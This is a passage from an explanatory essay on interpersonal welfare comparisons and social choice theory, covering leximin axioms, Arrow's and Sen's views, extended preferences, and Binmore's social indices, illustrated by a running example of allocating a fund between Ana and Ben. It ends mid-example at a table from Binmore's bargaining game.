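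In the mid-1970s Hammond and Steven Strasnick, a doctoral student in philosophy at Harvard, independently derived leximin from axioms. Sen gave a closely related derivation in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*. As Bosmans and Ooghe summarise Hammond's 1976 result, leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and a condition called Hammond equity. Strong Pareto is the ordinary Pareto principle, rather than the weak version in Arrow's theorem. Hammond equity applies when two people disagree about which of two outcomes is better and everyone else is indifferent. If one of the two is worse off than the other in both outcomes, society should not side against the worse-off person.

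Ben is worse off in X and Ana is worse off in Y, so they do not quite fit that description. To apply the condition, we can imagine another outcome, X*, which is X with their positions swapped.

| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 |
| X* | 30 | 90 |
| Y | 55 | 60 |

Anonymity makes X* exactly as good as X. Ana is worse off than Ben in both X* and Y, and she prefers Y. Under d'Aspremont and Gevers's version of the equity condition, Y is then strictly better than X*, and therefore also better than X. The argument works even if the fund could never bring about X*, because an unrestricted domain means the rule must cover imaginary cases too.

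When two people have opposed preferences, leximin favors the one who would be worse off if they lost. Here the judge compares Ana without an interpreter to Ben without a laptop. The judge doesn't need to know how good either person's life would be if they won.

Most choices in larger groups affect more than two people, but a condition about pairs can still decide them. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves that if a rule is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, it is equitable in the same sense for the whole society, provided that welfare functions are unrestricted and the rule respects independence. The result holds for both Suppes's criterion of justice and leximin.

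### Levels without an equity axiom

Hammond equity comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it already gives the worse-off person priority in every two-person conflict. D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin from much weaker assumptions: independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, co-ordinal invariance, separability and minimal equity. Separability means that if some people are indifferent between all the outcomes, how well off they are should not affect the ranking. Minimal equity only rules out leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which puts the best-off first.

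The priority for the worst-off now comes largely from co-ordinal invariance. In the choice between X* and Y, Ana rises from 30 to 55 while Ben falls from 90 to 60. Suppose instead that she rose only to 31 and he fell to 32. The four figures would be in the same order, so a rule that uses only that order must give the same verdict, even though Ana's gain is now tiny and Ben's loss is larger. The rule also cannot treat every such conflict as a tie, because one outcome could be made slightly better for both people without changing the order, and strong Pareto would then require a different verdict. It must therefore favor either the worse-off person in all such conflicts or the better-off person in all of them, and minimal equity excludes the second option.

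As printed, Arrow's final theorem about leximin omits separability, although one of the theorems leading up to it includes it. The condition is necessary when there are three or more people. For example, a rule for three people could compare the middle positions first, then the worst, then the best. This rule meets all the other conditions but violates separability. If Cara is at 10 in both outcomes, the middle position is 30 in X and 55 in Y, so the rule picks Y. If she is at 95 in both, the middle position is 90 in X and 60 in Y, so the rule picks X. Ben therefore loses the laptop because Cara is better off, even though the choice between X and Y doesn't affect her.

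A different rule follows if the judge can compare gains in utility but not levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities is then the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity.

| What the judge can compare between people | Rule that follows | Verdict for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One person dictates | X if Ana dictates, Y if Ben does |
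| Gains | Add up utilities | X, because 35 is more than 30 |
| Levels | Leximin | Y, because 55 is more than 30 |

The first row is d'Aspremont and Gevers's version of Arrow's theorem, which requires independence, strong Pareto and at least three outcomes. The result in the third row also requires separability and minimal equity.

In this framework, utilitarians and defenders of leximin differ only over which comparisons a judge may use. A judge who is confident about the order of the four positions but distrusts the numbers has a reason to use leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider a related argument, that leximin saves the effort of gathering information about gains, but they think it doesn't really do so. They think that once we allow any comparisons between people, it is natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains. They leave open which other rules would then satisfy the remaining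 axioms.

### Arrow's doubts about leximin

Arrow did not think these theorems proved that justice requires leximin. He pointed out, crediting Robert Nozick with the emphasis, that apart from the equity condition the axioms treat the best-off and the worst-off symmetrically. His minimal equity condition requires only one case in which the best-off person disagrees with everyone else and does not get their way. An equally modest-looking condition in favour of the best-off, combined with the same other axioms, would lead to leximax, so concern for the worst-off has to come from somewhere other than the ranking of positions.

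Few people would defend leximax, so this is not much of an objection to leximin, but it does limit the reasons we can give for it. The usual reason for helping the worst-off is that they gain more from each additional pound. That reason compares gains, so a judge who accepts only comparisons of levels cannot use it.

Arrow's other objection is to how leximin treats very small losses. If a new policy raised a thousand students from 60 to 90 and left Ben at 30, leximin would rank it above the status quo, because nobody loses. If the policy instead reduced Ben's welfare to 29.99, leximin would rank it below the status quo, however much the others gained. Arrow thought it reasonable to require continuity, meaning that a sufficiently small loss for the worst-off should not outweigh a large improvement for everyone else. Adding that requirement to the axioms for leximin produces another impossibility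 theorem.

Arrow anticipated the objection that continuity makes little sense when the numbers record only order, since 29.99 might as well be 10. We can measure how close two outcomes are by the goods people receive, such as money or hours of interpreting, and require that a tiny change in those goods not reverse a large improvement.

Arrow's most practical example was saving for future generations. Under leximin, we should not save for our descendants if they will be richer than we are. Yet most people think some investment is worthwhile if later generations gain more than we give up. Arrow concluded that comparing levels of welfare probably could not account for our intuitions about justice, and that judges may need to compare gains in welfare too.

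He also found it ironic that the axioms lead to a rule very like Rawls's difference principle, but stated in terms of utilities, which Rawls had avoided.

In his paper on Rawlsian axiomatics, Sen addresses Harsanyi's 1955 claim that a wish to reduce inequalities in welfare has no place in social judgements. Sen developed ordinal comparisons of welfare inequality in that paper, and the case of Ana and Ben shows how such comparisons are possible. Both figures for Y lie between the two figures for X, so the distance between Ana and Ben is smaller in Y however we stretch the common scale. A judge can therefore say that Y is more equal without measuring anyone's gain.

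### Sen's identity axiom

D'Aspremont and Gevers describe u(x, i) as person i's utility as the planner sees it, and they take the planner's judgements as given. Sen wanted to constrain those judgements. He discusses extended orderings in the chapter *Impersonality and Collective Quasi-Orderings* of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (first published in 1970). His identity axiom requires every judge to rank two positions of the same person as that person does. It is Harsanyi's principle of acceptance without the part about gambles, which Sen's rankings do not need.

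Suppes had described the exchange differently, with people swapping places as players in a game might but keeping their personal attributes. A judge may then rank things by the judge's own tastes. Suppose the fund can give Ana an interpreter and Ben headphones, or the reverse. If the judge values each item equally whoever receives it, the two outcomes are the same apart from an exchange of names, so Suppes's principle ranks them as equally just. If the headphones are slightly better in the second outcome, it ranks the second as more just. But Ana cannot use headphones and Ben does not sign, so both prefer the first outcome. Suppes's principle therefore contradicts the Pareto principle, which it was meant to extend.

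The identity axiom prevents this by requiring the judge to rank Ana with an interpreter above Ana with headphones, and Ben with headphones above Ben with an interpreter. The first outcome is therefore better for both.

A judge can satisfy the axiom and still decide wrongly, however. Suppose an observer who can hear values an interpreter by their own tastes, and puts (X, Ana) at 60 instead of 90. Harsanyi's averages become

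V(X) = (60 + 30) / 2 = 45,

V(Y) = (55 + 60) / 2 = 57.5.

The observer now buys the laptop, but would have chosen the interpreter with the correct figures. Yet 60 is still higher than 55, so the observer ranks Ana's two positions as she does. The observer would violate the axiom only if the estimate fell to 55 or below.

Harsanyi's stronger principle can rule out some of these mistakes. If a third outcome would leave Ana at 20, Y lies halfway between that outcome and X on her welfare scale. If her welfare figures are also her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, she is indifferent between Y and an even chance of the other two. An observer who puts X at 60 would place Y seven-eighths of the way from the third outcome to X. Acceptance rules this out because it requires the observer to agree with Ana about gambles as well.

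Leximin picks Y whether (X, Ana) is 60 or 90, so this mistake doesn't affect it, but a mistake about Ana's other position could. A hearing observer might think that Ana could manage well with written notes, when in fact she would fall below Ben. Neither the identity axiom nor the principle of acceptance reliably catches this mistake, because it concerns how Ana compares with Ben.

The identity axiom restricts only the judge's ranking, not how the judge arrives at it. A judge who has no idea what it is like to sign can still ask Ana which outcome she prefers. The axiom therefore doesn't require the judge to take on her tastes, which some would object is impossible. Adler raises a version of this objection for traits that an observer could not acquire without becoming someone else.

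### Tastes shaped by deprivation

Asking Ana may not be enough if hardship has changed what she wants. From the 1980s onwards, Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to limit their desires and take pleasure in small things, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. One of Sen's examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, although widows there were generally more deprived.

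This criticism counts against the identity axiom. A judge who faithfully adopts a deprived person's outlook may adopt that person's resignation too. Suppose Ana has gone without interpreters for years and no longer expects to follow what people say in class. She rates her life in Y at 55, but someone with the same life who knew what she was missing would rate it at 25. If the judge uses 55, leximin favours buying the laptop. If the judge uses 25, leximin favours the interpreter, because Ana would be worse off without the interpreter than Ben would be without the laptop, at 30. The sum of the figures favours X in both cases, but by a wider margin in the second (120 against 85, compared with 120 against 115).

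One reply is that the identity axiom concerns how a person ranks their own positions, while adaptation often affects how bad the worse position feels. Ana still prefers having an interpreter. The judge can accept that preference and still question the 55, so the objection is mainly to using reported satisfaction as a measure of her level of welfare. This reply does not cover people who have stopped wanting the better outcome. For them, a defender of preferences can appeal to what they would want with more information or experience. Harsanyi allowed this kind of correction when he excluded irrational preferences.

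Sen's own answer was to look at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. A judge can find out how much of a lecture Ana follows without an interpreter and whether she can take part in the discussion afterwards, and the answers don't depend on how resigned she is to her situation. The judge must still decide how much each ability contributes to her life, and a list of abilities does not by itself provide a common scale for Ana and Ben.

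But many deaf people who sign do not regard deafness as a deprivation, and they may be right about their own lives. A hearing judge who calls their contentment adaptive could end up relying on personal tastes that the identity axiom was meant to exclude. The judge should have evidence besides disagreement with Ana before discounting what she says. Useful evidence would include what other deaf students said after trying classes both with and without an interpreter, or whether Ana's own view changed once the offer was real.

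### Is a person more than a list of qualities?

Arrow also gives a formula for his single list of everything that affects satisfaction. Each outcome x gives person i an entry G_i(x) on the list, and one utility function over entries serves for everybody:

u(x, i) = u(G_i(x)).

This formula is a pure case of label invariance, because a name has no effect of its own on utility. If Ana and Ben had the same entry, down to their tastes and their memories of school, they would have the same utility.

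But Arrow was uneasy about it. He supported the list with a passage from Pascal, who asks whether someone who loves a person for their beauty really loves the person, since smallpox could destroy the beauty without killing the person. Pascal says the same of good judgement and memory, which people can lose without losing themselves. He concludes that we only ever love qualities, so we should stop mocking those who are honoured for their rank and office. Arrow thought this last remark should make us pause. If a person is only their qualities, then admiring someone for a title is no more superficial than admiring them for anything else.

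Arrow suspected that comparing people in this way denies their autonomy and "an element of mutual incommensurability" between them (translated from the Spanish edition). He was not sure he could defend this idea, but he said a feeling of this sort had made him reluctant to give up pure ordinalism, even though he wanted a basis for a theory of justice.

The objection seems stronger for love than for allocating a fund. A parent would not accept a replacement child with the same qualities. But a judge who would give Ana the money and refuse it to somebody with exactly the same needs, tastes and circumstances is favouring her for being Ana. The judge can treat the two alike without believing that they are interchangeable in every respect, because the list only has to cover what affects their claims.

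The part about incommensurability is harder to answer. Perhaps no fact settles whether a life spent signing with close friends is better or worse than one spent composing music. A judge can leave some pairs of positions unranked, as Adler's theory allows, but will then sometimes reach no verdict. In particular, leximin fails for Ana and Ben if their two losing positions are unranked relative to each other.

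Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that extended preferences are easier to make sense of conceptually than critics have supposed. This helps somewhat to answer the charge that interpersonal comparisons of well-being are meaningless. But they conclude that extended preferences are not a promising way to defend the theory that well-being consists in satisfying preferences.

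### When judges rank the positions differently

Arrow's construction requires everyone to rank the positions the same way, although he admitted that they might not. If their extended orderings differ, society has to combine them before it can apply leximin.

Suppose three judges rank Ana, Ben and Cara from worst off to best off if the fund gave nobody any money. The first judge ranks them Ana, Ben, Cara; the second, Ben, Cara, Ana; and the third, Cara, Ana, Ben. A majority thinks Ana is worse off than Ben, a majority thinks Ben is worse off than Cara, and a majority thinks Cara is worse off than Ana. This is Condorcet's circle again, this time in the judges' opinions about welfare.

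The identity axiom cannot break the circle because it only makes the judges agree about two positions of the same person. These three positions belong to three different people, so the judges can rank them in any order. Arrow's theorem then applies, with the positions as the alternatives and the judges as the voters. Any procedure that always ranks the three positions, respects unanimity and satisfies independence will let one judge dictate the ranking.

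*Possibility Theorems with Interpersonally Comparable Welfare Levels* (Kevin Roberts, 1980) studies social choice with extended orderings, and dictatorship is again a central topic. Kotaro Suzumura's 1996 survey asks how far extended sympathy can help overcome Arrow's results, and it also includes variants of the dictatorship theorem. Extended sympathy offers a way around Arrow's results if everyone agrees on one ranking of positions, but conflicting rankings can bring the same problem back.

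With only two people, majority voting still gives a consistent ranking if the number of judges is odd and every judge respects the identity axiom and allows no ties. Any cycle of three positions must include two that belong to the same person, say Ana. Every judge who ranks her worse position above one of Ben's also ranks her better position above it, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. The judges can vote on whether Ana without an interpreter is worse off than Ben without a laptop, and leximin can then be applied to the result.

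For larger groups, Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, consider three ways of avoiding an Arrow-type problem and recommend giving up independence. One rule that does this is a points system. If each judge gives two points to the person they consider worst off, one to the next and none to the last, Ana, Ben and Cara get three points each. This result is consistent, since it ranks the three as equally badly off. But the comparison between Ana and Ben could now depend on where a judge places Cara, and Ana may reasonably object that Cara is irrelevant to it.

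Another possibility is to use only the comparisons on which all the judges agree. This never produces a circular ranking, and it would be enough to reject any claim that only one judge supports. But it also gives every judge a veto, so one partisan for Ben could prevent a finding that Ana is worse off.

We could also treat the disagreement as a sign that somebody is mistaken. If there is a fact about whether Ana or Ben is worse off, a judge who has taught both deaf and hearing students may deserve more weight than one who has never met a deaf person. This fits Arrow's remark that the judgements are partly guesses. Weighting judges by experience doesn't help if they know the same facts and still disagree about how much it matters to follow a conversation.

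Letting one judge's ranking prevail may be less alarming than the word "dictator" suggests. Arrow's original dictator gets whatever outcome he prefers. A judge who ranks positions but must respect the identity axiom and then apply leximin cannot openly favor himself, though he could still cheat by ranking his own positions too low. Suppes made a similar suggestion in 1966. Two people in conflict could appoint an arbitrator they both trust, who would rank the positions using what the arbitrator knows of their needs and wants. They would still have to agree on whom to appoint, and two arbitrators with equally good reputations might decide in favor of different people.

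## Can one observer rank lives on behalf of everyone?

Two arbitrators can know the same facts, reason without mistakes, and still rank Ana's and Ben's positions differently. If each ranking only expresses the arbitrator's own values, Ana can ask why those values should decide what she gets. Harsanyi and Arrow thought that fully informed observers would all have the same extended preferences, so any one of them could rank lives on behalf of everyone.

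### Causes and objects

Suppose Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes, and Neil would rather be the banker. Something in their genes or upbringing must explain the difference. Harsanyi proposed including such causes in the descriptions of the two lives. Olga and Neil would then compare an academic's life, including the history that produces a taste for academia, with a banker's life, including the history that produces a taste for money. He argued that they would rank these fuller descriptions the same way because the laws of psychology are the same for everybody.

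Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains what is wrong with this argument. Imagine that the weight you put on comfort, as opposed to excitement, is your age divided by 100. With c units of comfort and e units of excitement, we can write your utility at age t as

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If you have 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.81 at age 30 to 3.97 at age 70. This doesn't mean that you would like to be older. Age causes your preferences here, but the formula contains no information about how you feel about age. If we divide it by t/100, we get

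V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which ranks comfort and excitement in exactly the same way at every age. Yet V falls from 12.70 to 5.68 over the same forty years.

Harsanyi's universal formula has the same structure. We can write it as U(x, i; k), where (x, i) is the position and k stands for everything that shaped the person judging it. The formula is the same for everyone, but it contains a separate ranking of positions for each value of k. When Olga imagines being a banker who loves money, she changes i but not k, so she still judges that life as someone who loves knowledge. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested that moving a cause into the description of a life removes its influence on the person judging, which Broome calls "a fantasy". Broome names MacKay's *Extended Sympathy and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1986) as another important discussion of Harsanyi's argument,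 though one that does not make this point.

Judging each life by the preferences of the person who lives it would not repair the formula. The academic's number and the banker's number would then come from two different utility functions. We could rescale either function without changing anybody's preferences, which was the original problem with Ana's and Ben's separate scales.

Another argument for a shared ranking doesn't depend on causes. If you took on all of Ana's traits, nothing of you would be left, so her position would be exactly as good for you as it is for her. The same goes for anyone else. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore prefer the same positions. Your preference cannot make it true that Ana is better off than Ben. If it only tracks a fact about them, you may be mistaken, so the argument shows at most that rational, well-informed observers would agree.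 Broome doubts even that. He would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values the chance to add to knowledge, while the adviser values an opulent life, and he thinks neither of them is irrational.

Broome has no doubt that we can compare how well off different people are, but he thinks the comparisons need some basis other than preferences. His objection is also compatible with a lot of agreement. Olga and Neil may never agree about careers, but they could both think that a student who can't follow her lectures is worse off than one who has to borrow a computer.

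### Traits an observer cannot take on

Adler raises a problem that arises before any disagreement. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. Under Harsanyi's method, she has to consider being born in the first century BC and ruling Egypt. But a woman born then would plausibly have been somebody other than Sue Dean, in which case Sue is being asked for a preference about something impossible. Adler's argument requires only that people have some traits, whether or not birth date is one of them, that they could not gain or lose without ceasing to be themselves.

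For Ana and Ben, this depends on what makes someone the same person. A hearing judge could presumably have been born deaf. But if a person's identity depends on their memories and experiences, the judge may not be able to take on Ana's whole life of signing and remain the same person.

Adler considers several ways to avoid this problem. Sue could leave out the traits she cannot have, but those might matter to how well the life goes. She could compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside, but then Shakespeare would be no better off than "Fakespeare", who has all the same experiences but whose plays are junk. She could forget who she is, but she would also lose the self-knowledge she needs for a well-informed preference, such as knowing whether her parents indoctrinated her. Or she could think "I am Cleopatra", as an actor might. Adler objects that Sue would know this to be fiction,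 and people want different things from fiction than from life. She might prefer a story about an addict who dies just after resolving to quit over one about a contented accountant, without thinking that the addict has the better life.

An observer's preferences between positions can also reflect her concern for others rather than how well off she would be in each position. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. Other things being equal, the richest person is better off than the poorest. But an observer who cares equally about all five may not mind which of those two she is, because the distribution is the same either way. Harsanyi's observer therefore has to rank positions by self-interest, and be impartial only because she has an equal chance of being each person.

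Adler's remedy is to replace empathy with sympathy. Sue can care about Cleopatra without becoming her, and can ask, for Cleopatra's sake, whether a quick death by snakebite would be better than life in a Roman prison. Adler also relies on Sue's judgement of which of two different people is better off. This sounds circular as an account of what "better off" means, but he compares it with colour. We can say that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers, and find out whether it does by asking them. The comparison works less well where observers disagree about who is better off, since people with normal eyesight rarely disagree about whether something is red.

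Sympathy also makes it easier to overrule people. Adler allows a sympathetic observer to prefer a healthier life for someone who would rather enjoy himself, which Harsanyi's principle of acceptance forbids. A hearing judge who cares about Ana could likewise decide that lip-reading lessons would be better for her than an interpreter. For readers who find this too paternalistic, Adler offers a second version of his theory, in which each person's self-interested preferences determine how their own positions rank.

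### Wanting to be someone else

Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense without sympathy or amnesia. They start from a story by the philosopher John Perry, who noticed that someone in the supermarket was spilling sugar but did not straighten the sack in his own trolley until he believed "I am making a mess". They argue that preferences, like this belief, can be about who one is as well as what the world is like, and such preferences rank positions.

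Sue can therefore prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare even though she knows she is neither, just as Arrow's sick person can prefer to be well. This mostly answers Adler's point about fiction, as long as we ask Sue which life she would rather live, not which story she would rather read.

Their case against using these preferences to defend the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being starts from two plausible requirements, which can conflict:

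- If a person prefers one outcome to another for themselves, it is better for them.
- If everybody would rather be in one position than in another, that position is better.

Two possible outcomes for Olga and Neil show the conflict. In w, Olga teaches at a badly run university and Neil works at a badly run bank. In z, Olga works at a well-run bank and Neil teaches at a well-run university. Suppose each of them gives a position 10 points if it is in the career they themselves admire, 3 points if the workplace is well run, and 1 point if the job suits the tastes of the person who has it.

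| Position | Olga's score | Neil's score |
|---|---|---|
| (w, Olga): badly run university | 11 | 1 |
| (z, Olga): well-run bank | 3 | 13 |
| (w, Neil): badly run bank | 1 | 11 |
| (z, Neil): well-run university | 13 | 3 |

Olga prefers w for herself, so (w, Olga) is better than (z, Olga). Both would rather be Olga at the well-run bank than Neil at the badly run one, so (z, Olga) is better than (w, Neil). Neil prefers w for himself, so (w, Neil) is better than (z, Neil). Finally, both would rather be Neil at the well-run university than Olga at the badly run one, so (z, Neil) is better than (w, Olga), which completes a cycle. If everybody else in society has the two preferences that Olga and Neil share, no consistent ranking can meet both requirements.

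The principle of acceptance would prevent this, because Olga would have to rank Neil's two positions as Neil does. But Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that rational people must follow it. Harsanyi defended it by appealing to consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's interests depend on their own preferences, not on what others think is good for them. But in one of Greaves and Lederman's examples, Quinn fully respects Petra's right to order meat, yet would still rather eat fish if he were Petra and had her tastes. Pattanaik argued that an observer has to imagine being the other person, but two people can imagine the same life equally well and react to it differently.

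A defender could define rationality so that a rational and informed person never disagrees with the facts about what is better. Then, if two rational people have opposite preferences about two positions, neither position can be better than the other. A single rational person who thinks education is harmful could prevent us from saying that an educated person is better off than an otherwise similar uneducated one. The defender could add that rational people always agree, but this would make the account circular. A position would be better because rational people prefer it, and their preferences would be rational because they match what is better.

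Requiring observers to give more weight to other people's tastes, which is weaker than requiring acceptance, does not reliably prevent the circle. If a suitable job is worth 5 points instead of 1, the unanimity in the table disappears, because Olga now ranks being Neil at the badly run bank (5) above being herself at the well-run one (3). But the circle returns if a well-run workplace is then worth 8 points. When a suitable job is worth m points, any workplace value between m and m + 10 produces the circle. In this example, the circle becomes impossible only if Olga and Neil stop awarding the 10 points for careers they themselves admire and value each career by the tastes of the person who has it. Since that is the same as acceptance, Greaves and Lederman seem to be right that acceptance is hard to replace.

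Their argument is much weaker against a judge of fairness, who need not believe that well-being is preference satisfaction. A judge can follow acceptance as a rule of the job, much as a court interpreter translates opinions she doesn't share. The rule determines how Olga ranks Neil's two positions, but she still has to decide how they compare with her own.

### Comparisons from other sources

Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives to extended preferences. One is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people, as when we say that one child wants the ice cream more than another does. The other is to compare outcomes by their place in each person's own ranking, so that Ana's second-best outcome counts as equal to Ben's second-best.

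*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* raises the serious objection that counting places relies on an arbitrary count of the alternatives. With only X and Y available, Ana and Ben each have one outcome above their worse one. Suppose we then list three models of laptop as separate outcomes. Ben would prefer any of them to X, so three outcomes are above his worst. Ana doesn't care which model Ben gets, so she still has only one outcome above hers. Ben now appears to be worse off than Ana, only because the list is longer. If we allow gambles, there are infinitely many alternatives above and below any outcome in the middle.

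Caradonna and Raines look for a common measure outside people's minds. They consider a "virtual commodity", which is any consistent way of adding t units of something to an outcome. It can measure a person's utility if adding the same amount to two outcomes never changes which one the person prefers, and adding more is always an improvement. A commodity that satisfies both axioms for everyone can serve as the common unit that their test of comparability requires. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on these comparisons of gains, and who satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, must add up people's utilities. The result resembles d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem about sums, but the common unit justifies comparing gains, which the earlier theorem assumed.

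The test can rule out methods that economists use. One such method measures a household's utility by the money it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is now. In an example with three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue, the total of these amounts is higher under one tax. But no common unit can justify adding them, and utilities that do share a unit have a higher total under the other tax.

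But for two people, the test may exclude very little. Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about their own share of some money. If one unit is £1 for each of them, a pound adds the same utility for both. A unit of £1 for Ana and 10p for Ben satisfies the axioms equally well, but then each pound for Ben adds as much utility as ten for Ana. A planner who maximised the sum of these utilities would give Ben everything. Robbins's visitor could choose a unit that favours his own caste in the same way and still pass the test. The method also compares only gains, so it cannot show which of two people is worse off.

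*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) uses what people want for one another to weigh one person's gains against another's. People have preferences over lotteries of social outcomes, each of which consists of an outcome for every person. Mori assumes that nobody minds how their own outcome is correlated with other people's, so each person's utility can be split into a part about their own outcome and a part about everyone else's. Under the main axiom, individual sovereignty, if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. If society also follows expected-utility theory, its utility must be a weighted sum of the parts about people's own outcomes, and what people want for others can affect only the weights.

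To determine the weights, Mori assumes that everyone gives some weight to everyone else and respects how others rank their own outcomes. Mori then adds three axioms:

- Independence of outside concerns: a choice that affects only one group depends only on what people prefer for that group.
- Unanimity: if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which preferences.

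With three or more people, exactly one rule satisfies all three. If α_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, society's weight on person j is the geometric mean

(α_1j × α_2j × … × α_nj)^(1/n).

Suppose Ana gives Ben's gains half the weight of her own, Ben gives his own gains twice the weight of Ana's, and Cara weights them equally. Society's weight on Ben relative to Ana is the cube root of ½ × 2 × 1, which is 1, so Ana gets the laptop because her gain of 35 exceeds Ben's gain of 30. If Cara also gives Ben double weight, that weight becomes the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Ben's gain then counts as 37.8, which exceeds Ana's 35, so he gets the laptop.

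But Cara may have favoured Ben because she looks down on deaf people. Mori recognises that society would inherit prejudices about race, gender and class, and that people with many friends could count for more. Mori sees this as a reason for courts and constitutions that respond less directly to people's preferences. A judge of fairness is supposed to provide that kind of protection, so it would be odd for the judge to base the weights on the same prejudices.

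Mori's rule can also reject a policy that everyone wants. In one of Mori's examples, the first person weights all three people equally, while the second and third each give the other only an eighth of the weight they give themselves and the first person. Society's weights are then 1, ½ and ½. Suppose a policy costs the first person 10.5 points and gives the other two 10 points each. The first person is willing to make the sacrifice because the total rises by 9.5. The other two also favor the policy, since each sees a net gain of 0.75 by their own weights. But by society's weights the policy is a net loss of 0.5, so the rule rejects it.

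### What to do when observers differ

Since none of these methods guarantees a single correct ranking, a judge needs a way to handle disagreement. Suppose two observers agree about Ana and about how much the laptop would add to Ben's life, but the second rates Ben's current life much higher than the first does.

| | Observer 1 | Observer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X: interpreter for Ana | Ana 90, Ben 30 | Ana 90, Ben 70 |
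| Y: laptop for Ben | Ana 55, Ben 60 | Ana 55, Ben 100 |

Both observers find that the total is 5 points larger in X than in Y. Under leximin, the first favours Y and the second favours X, because they disagree about who would be worse off after losing. So whether their disagreement matters depends on which rule the judge applies.

The judge could insist on one ranking, by choosing one observer's or combining both. This always produces a verdict, but Ana and Ben would not learn that it depended on a disputed comparison. The case for a single ranking would be stronger if people in a society already shared a standard, as Binmore thinks they tend to.

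Adler's Pooling Rule gives a partial order, because it keeps only the comparisons that every observer accepts. The rule treats observers equally and never directly contradicts how people rank their own positions, provided those people are among the observers. In the example, it ranks four of the six pairs, leaving (X, Ana) unranked against (Y, Ben) and (Y, Ana) unranked against (X, Ben). Leximin cannot rank X against Y without the second comparison.

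A partial order of positions also discards the useful fact that the two observers agree about the gains. A judge who keeps both sets of figures can apply the chosen rule to each and announce a verdict whenever the results match. Here, adding up welfare favours X on both sets, even though the observers disagree about how well off Ben is. The same method works for a range of estimates. If observers put Ben's gain anywhere between 24 and 33 points, Ana's gain of 35 is larger on every estimate. If some put it at 39, the judge can say that the verdict depends on how much the laptop would help Ben, and look for better evidence about that.

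When the observers remain divided, the judge should not report a tie. If Ana's and Ben's claims were equal, a small extra benefit for Ana, such as £5, would decide the case in her favour, but £5 would not resolve a disagreement between an observer who puts Ben's gain at 24 and one who puts it at 39. The fund may still toss a coin, but only because it has to spend the money, not because anyone has found the claims to be equal.

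Unanimous verdicts become rarer as observers are added, so it matters whose rankings the judge counts. Greaves and Lederman remark that merely being one person rather than another plausibly makes no difference to well-being. A judge can use this to screen observers by swapping names and group labels while keeping needs, tastes and circumstances the same, and excluding any observer whose figures change. Robbins's visitor would fail unless he could point to a real difference between the castes. Olga and Neil would both pass, because neither's admiration for a career depends on who has it, and the judge would have to accept their disagreement.

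## Where do empathetic preferences come from in Binmore's theory?

Olga and Neil disagree about careers, but people who grew up in the same place settle many smaller questions of fairness without discussion, such as whose turn it is to wash the dishes or how much each guest may take when food is running short. Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, thinks they can do this because they have learned the same way of weighing one person's gains against another's. He set out the theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and more briefly in *Natural Justice* (2005). It mainly explains how people came to judge fairness as they do, and Binmore scorns philosophers who claim to know how people ought to judge it.

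### One exchange rate

Binmore distinguishes personal preferences from empathetic preferences, his name for extended preferences. Ana's preference for an interpreter over captions is personal. If she thinks it would be worse to be Ben without a laptop than to be herself without an interpreter, she has an empathetic preference. This need not make her kinder, since she can believe that Ben would be worse off and still try to get the money.

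For two people, the principle of acceptance settles almost everything about an empathetic preference, because the observer can only rescale each person's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, u_A and u_B:

v(x, Ana) = a·u_A(x) + c,

v(x, Ben) = b·u_B(x) + d.

The zero and unit of the observer's own scale are arbitrary, so only two things remain open: how Ana's starting point compares with Ben's, and the ratio a/b, which is the exchange rate between their utility scales. In the version of the theory that Binmore thinks fits everyday life, the observer treats the two starting points as equally good, so only the exchange rate remains open.

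Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, expresses the rate through two "social indices", w_A and w_B. If Ana's index is 2 and Ben's is 1, two units of utility for Ana count as much as one for Ben. He considers two rules that use these indices. The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest value of

u_A/w_A + u_B/w_B.

The egalitarian rule measures each person's gain from the status quo, s, and picks the best outcome at which

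(u_A − s_A)/w_A = (u_B − s_B)/w_B.

If no available outcome makes the two rescaled gains exactly equal, we can choose the outcome where the smaller gain is largest. This is maximin applied to rescaled gains, so it differs from leximin, which is based on how well off people end up.

Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* reproduces a game from *Natural Justice* that shows what the indices do. In the game, Ana and Ben want to study together at one of ten places. If they fail to agree, Ana gets 4 and Ben gets 2.

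| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 0 | 6 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| Ben's utility | 36 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

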